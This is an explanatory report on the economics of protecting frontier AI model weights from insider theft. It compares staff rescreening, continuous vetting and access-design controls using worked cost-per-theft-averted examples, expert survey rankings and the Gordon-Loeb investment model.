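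Besides the fee, a company bears the cost of the wait for a result, the continuing subscription and the overhead of running a cleared facility, according to *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, a blog post on a job board for people with clearances. The wait can cost the most. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year and can do nothing useful for two months, the company loses about $67,000, 11 times the price of the investigation. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn that DCSA already has a substantial backlog, which adding AI staff could lengthen.

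Investigating false alarms also takes time. Suppose a developer rescreens 200 people a year and wrongly flags 16 percent of them, the error rate in the National Research Council's polygraph example. If each of the 32 cases takes 40 hours at $200 an hour, the follow-up costs $256,000. Background checks should raise fewer false alarms, but each one may offend the honest employee it flags. If the programme drove away one extra person a year, and replacing them cost a year's pay, that would add $400,000, as much as the 200 rescreenings themselves. Mitch and colleagues see a larger danger in the government requiring formal clearances, which would shut out many of the foreign-born researchers the field relies on.

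### What access design costs

The main cost of access design is people's time. A team of 25 engineers at $400,000 each would cost $10 million a year. Approvals add little, since the 2,400 yearly requests in the earlier example would take 600 hours, worth $120,000 at $200 an hour.

Slower research could cost far more. If 180 researchers lose direct access to the weights and each loses 5 percent of their working time, the developer loses $3.6 million a year in salaries. The loss would be larger if slower experiments delayed a new model. Mitch and colleagues note that labs racing one another may see security as a costly constraint and feel pressure to cut corners.

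In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one person who spoke to Reuters for an investigation carried by AsiaOne. The person gave no headcount, but if OpenAI had 400 production engineers, the move would take up 100 of them and cost $40 million a year at the same pay, plus the value of whatever they would otherwise have built. Only part of that sum would protect weights, because the work covers OpenAI's internal systems generally.

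The same article quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, as writing that AI leaders under such competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The reassignment is some evidence against this, although it came after years of staff complaints and is known from a single source.

Protection against the most capable states costs much more still. Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale data centres at RAND's highest security level would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them. Most of that money would go towards defending against threats other than ordinary employees.

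### A worked comparison

Every input in this example is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| People who can reach the weights | 200 |
| Chance that each of them tries to steal in a year | 1 in 2,000 |
| Attempts that succeed without either measure | All |
| Rescreening | $2,000 per person, once a year |
| Thefts that rescreening prevents | 10 percent |
| Access design | $10 million a year |
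| People who can still reach the weights afterwards | 20 |
| Attempts that then succeed | One in five |

Without either measure, the developer expects 200 × 0.0005 × 1 = 0.1 thefts a year. Rescreening prevents a tenth of those, or 0.01 a year. Access design leaves 20 × 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.002 thefts a year, so it prevents 0.098.

| Measure | Cost per year | Thefts averted per year | Cost per theft averted | Risk left |
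|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescreen all 200 | $400,000 | 0.01 | $40 million | 90% |
| Access design | $10 million | 0.098 | $102 million | 2% |
| Then rescreen the remaining 20 | $40,000 | 0.0002 | $200 million | 1.8% |

Rescreening staff averts more thefts per dollar than limiting their access, but it leaves 90 percent of the risk. Limiting access removes nearly all of the risk, at about two and a half times the cost per theft averted. Once access is limited, rescreening becomes the less cost-effective option, because the thefts it guards against would probably fail anyway.

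A developer that picked the lowest price per theft prevented would therefore stop too early. The better choice depends on what a theft would cost. If access design came only as a single package, a developer that would lose less than $40 million from a theft should buy neither measure. Between $40 million and about $109 million, it should only rescreen. Above $109 million, access design is worth its price, and above $200 million, so is rescreening the remaining 20 people.

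Today's most capable models are probably well above all these figures. Gekker and colleagues estimate that the research and development behind current weights cost billions of dollars. That spending is an imperfect guide to the loss from a theft, since the developer keeps its copy but loses its lead over competitors and its control over how people use the model.

### Where the ranking flips

The price per theft averted by rescreening simplifies to

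cost per rescreening / (p × s × share of thefts prevented) = $2,000 / (0.0005 × 1 × 0.1) = $40 million

The number of people doesn't affect the cost per theft averted, because doubling it doubles both the bill and the thefts averted. For access design, as for reassessment, that cost varies inversely with p. If theft is five times rarer, both measures cost five times as much per theft averted, and their ranking stays the same. A developer can therefore rank them without knowing p, the input it knows least about, but p still matters for deciding whether to buy either.

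| Change to the example | Rescreening, per theft averted | Access design, per theft averted | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $102 million | Rescreening |
| One person in 500 tries each year | $10 million | $26 million | Rescreening |
| One person in 5,000 tries each year | $100 million | $255 million | Rescreening |
| Rescreening prevents 2 percent of thefts | $200 million | $102 million | Access design |
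| Rescreening prevents 30 percent of thefts | $13 million | $102 million | Rescreening |
| Access design costs $3 million a year | $40 million | $31 million | Access design |
| Access design costs $40 million a year | $40 million | $408 million | Rescreening |
| 1,000 people start with access | $40 million | $20 million | Access design |

The ranking reverses if rescreening prevents less than about 4 percent of thefts, if access design costs less than $3.9 million a year, or if more than about 500 people start with access. The 500-person threshold assumes that the engineering cost stays the same for a larger staff. That is plausible for the central systems, but lost research time grows with the number of researchers.

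The 10 percent figure for rescreening is hard to confirm or refute because it depends on how long warning signs are visible before a theft, which varies with the thief's motive. A yearly check that catches four in five would-be thieves who are showing signs would reach about 10 percent if the signs were visible for six weeks.

Including hidden costs narrows the gap in cost per theft averted. With the false alarms and the extra resignation, rescreening costs about $1.06 million a year, or $106 million per theft averted. With approval time and slowed research, access design costs $13.7 million a year, or $140 million per theft averted.

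More frequent rescreening would remove more risk. If the signs last six weeks and the developer checks everyone monthly, a check always comes in time, and the programme stops 80 percent of thefts for $4.8 million a year, or $60 million per theft averted. But at the polygraph example's error rate, honest employees would face 384 false alarms a year, nearly two each. Investigating those raises the cost to $98 million per theft averted, about the same as access design, which leaves a tenth as much risk.

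Continuous vetting is far cheaper. At DCSA's rate, enrolling 200 people costs $16,680 a year. It would match yearly rescreening on cost per thief stopped if it stopped one would-be thief in 240. A developer that can get government vetting for its staff should therefore probably take it even if the automated checks find very little, though it would still have to deal with false alarms.

### Pricing the cheap steps separately

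The parts of access design differ widely in what they achieve for their cost. Suppose 80 of the 200 people have not used their access for months. An engineer could find them in the logs and remove their access in 500 hours, at a cost of $100,000. The developer then adds two-person approval for the other 120, which takes three engineers and 3,600 hours of approvals a year. Assume that half of thieves wait until they have a genuine task, so approval doesn't stop them, and that approvers catch four in five of the rest. Finally, the developer builds research interfaces and reduces the number of people with direct access to 20.

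| Step | Cost per year | Thefts averted per year | Cost per theft averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unused access | $0.1 million | 0.04 | $2.5 million |
| Require two-person approval | $1.9 million | 0.024 | $80 million |
| Build interfaces and cut access to 20 people | $8 million | 0.034 | $235 million |

Together, the steps still cost $10 million and avert 0.098 thefts. Per theft averted, removing unused access costs a sixteenth as much as rescreening, and the interfaces cost about six times as much as rescreening. A developer that compares rescreening only with the whole package will miss that it belongs between the cheap and the expensive parts of access design.

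The cost given for removing access holds only if the 80 people can't get it back just by asking. The saving is also one-time. In later years, the developer pays mainly to keep access from expanding again, which it can do with a yearly review of the logs.

Testing approvers with fake requests is another cheap step. Suppose a developer where 20 people still have access spends $20,000 a year on such tests, and the tests cut the share of dishonest requests that approvers miss from one in five to one in 20. That prevents 20 × 0.0005 × 0.15 = 0.0015 thefts a year, at about $13 million per theft. Rescreening the same 20 people would cost $200 million per theft prevented.

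All these figures cover only the theft of weights. Rescreening and continuous vetting also help protect secret techniques that staff carry in their heads, which most controls on weights do not protect. If half the value of rescreening came from that protection, its cost per weight theft prevented would make it look twice as expensive as it really is. Narrower permissions also prevent outages and limit what outsiders can do with an employee's stolen credentials.

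### How experts ranked the options

The nearest direct evidence is a survey of expert opinion. Gekker and colleagues scored 68 possible projects in AI security for importance and cost-effectiveness. Fourteen people at a workshop, half of them from industry, rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts on it. Gekker and colleagues then calculated

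cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score | Place in the published top tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-backed background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 | 10th for cost-effectiveness |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | 4th for importance |
| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.03 | 8th for importance |

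Experts rated the two hardware projects as more important than background checks, but background checks scored 24 times as high as confidential computing on cost-effectiveness. The checks ranked eleventh on raw cost-effectiveness scores but tenth in the published list, because a project on auditing AI companies qualified for both lists and was published only in the one for importance.

The ranking is consistent with the worked example, in which vetting removes less risk at a lower price. But this is weak support, because "cost" in the ranking means effort, including organisational complexity and the difficulty of coordination, rather than dollars. The formula also gives neglected areas higher scores. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 10 scores 4 if nobody is working on it and 0.4 if nine teams are.

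Counting existing efforts against an approach makes sense for a funder deciding where another team would help most, but an AI developer choosing how to protect its weights benefits from those efforts. When cloud providers and chip makers are already building confidential computing, the developer can buy it instead of inventing it. The published scores imply a denominator roughly 40 times larger for confidential computing than for background checks, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from effort and how much from crowding.

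To calculate the importance scores, Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a few top ratings dominate the average. For example, seven ratings of 4 and three of 5 give an average of 37. Experts also disagreed more about background checks than about confidential computing. On the original scale, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.13 for background checks and 0.52 for confidential computing, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

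Some of the people who ran the study could profit from its recommendations. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the scoring. Another co-author helped found a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure of these interests and asked them to look for bias. The interests are most relevant to red-teaming, audits and agent oversight, and less relevant to the choice between vetting staff and building secure hardware.

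The comparison also omits cheap forms of access design, such as removing unused access or requiring two people to approve a request. Neither top-ten list includes these, as the experts were choosing projects for the whole field and a company can take these steps on its own. Their ranking therefore compares vetting with two of the most ambitious forms of access design, and the worked example also finds vetting cheaper than those forms per theft averted.

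### Why incident data cannot settle it

Thefts of model weights are too rare for researchers to compare developers by their theft records. Suppose ten developers are identical except that five rescreen their staff. In the worked example, rescreening lowers expected thefts from 0.1 to 0.09 a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 15,000 years of records from each group, or 3,000 years from each company. Access design lowers expected thefts from 0.1 to 0.002 a year, so they would need about 80 years of records from each group, or 16 years from each company, for the same chance of detecting it. The models, staff and attackers would change long before either comparison was finished.

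An outsider can learn little about a developer's security from the absence of reported thefts. A developer with an expected rate of 0.1 thefts a year has a 61 percent chance of having none in five years, while one with a rate of 0.002 has a 99 percent chance. Some thefts also go undetected, and a company that detects one may not disclose it. Developers that expect more attacks may buy more protection, so the best-protected companies could report the most thefts.

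Assessors of other vetting programmes have had the same difficulty. Workers who need unescorted access to secure areas of US ports must pass checks of terrorist, criminal and immigration records and pay a $125.25 fee that covers five years. Congress asked for an assessment of the programme's costs and benefits. The research centre that did it, which RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), could not estimate the security benefit, according to DHS's *Results from the Assessment of the Risk Mitigation Value* (2020).

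It instead calculated that a rule requiring electronic card readers, at $37.7 million a year, would have to prevent one smaller attack every 54 years or one larger attack every 195 years to break even. The assessors doubted that it would, because so few people try to attack ports. They also found that the programme would miss an attacker with a clean history.

Counts of people caught by a check are easier to find but harder to use. Mitch and colleagues report that a US programme screening workers at chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Nobody knows how many of them would have attacked a plant, so we can't tell from the count how many attacks the screening prevented.

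An AI developer can do the same break-even calculation. If a theft would cost it $1 billion, rescreening at $400,000 a year breaks even by preventing one theft every 2,500 years, and access design at $10 million a year by preventing one every 100 years. In the worked example, rescreening prevents one theft every 100 years and access design prevents one every 10. Rescreening would still break even if staff were 25 times less likely to steal than the example assumes, and access design would if they were almost ten times less likely.

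### The Gordon-Loeb model

A developer also has to decide how much to spend in total. The best-known answer is a model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) sets it out, a company starts with v, the chance of a breach, and L, the loss if one happens. Spending an extra amount z lowers the chance to S(z, v), so

net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. For two broad classes of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss expected without that spending.

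*Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of a database with a 20 percent chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, so the expected loss is $20 million. If spending z million dollars lowers that chance to 0.2 / (1 + z), the first million halves the expected loss, saving $10 million. The second saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth $1 million. A fifth would save less than it costs, so the company stops at $4 million, or 20 percent of the original expected loss.

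The model also sets a ceiling on the budget for protecting model weights. In the worked example, a developer that would lose $200 million per theft expects to lose $20 million a year, so its ceiling is $7.4 million. The access design package costs $10 million, which is above the ceiling, yet it would save $19.6 million. The ceiling fails here because the developer must buy the whole package or none of it, so it gets no return until it has spent the full $10 million. If the developer buys the parts separately, it should stop after two-person approval, which costs $2 million, well under the ceiling. Adding the interfaces would cost $8 million and save only $6.8 million.

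The ceiling therefore depends on adopting measures in the right order. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out more generally that the 37 percent rule assumes a company will find the best measures for any given budget. A developer that builds interfaces before it removes unused access can stay under the ceiling and still waste most of its money.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the Gordon-Loeb ceiling to controls on AI agents and describes spending above it as over-insuring. That advice is risky when the attacker can respond. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. It finds that the ceiling is too low in many cases, and that the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The original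 model also holds the threat constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts, which may better describe theft of model weights if each new release draws several thieves at once.

Nobody has confirmed the model with real breaches. In an interview with ActiveCyber, *Learn the Fundamentals of the Gordon Loeb Cyber Investment Model*, Gordon said that a simple simulation had supported the model, but that testing it in a real organisation would take many repeated trials. A developer can't get that many trials for thefts of its weights.

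The formula's result also depends heavily on whose losses the developer counts. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems, and that a company that invests heavily alone falls behind competitors that don't. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version of the Gordon-Loeb model that adds the harm to others to the company's own loss. Suppose a theft costs the developer $200 million and everyone else $2 billion. The ceiling rises from $7.4 million to about $81 million a year, and the interfaces that would save the company $6.8 million would save society about $75 million. A developer that counts only its own losses would not build them.
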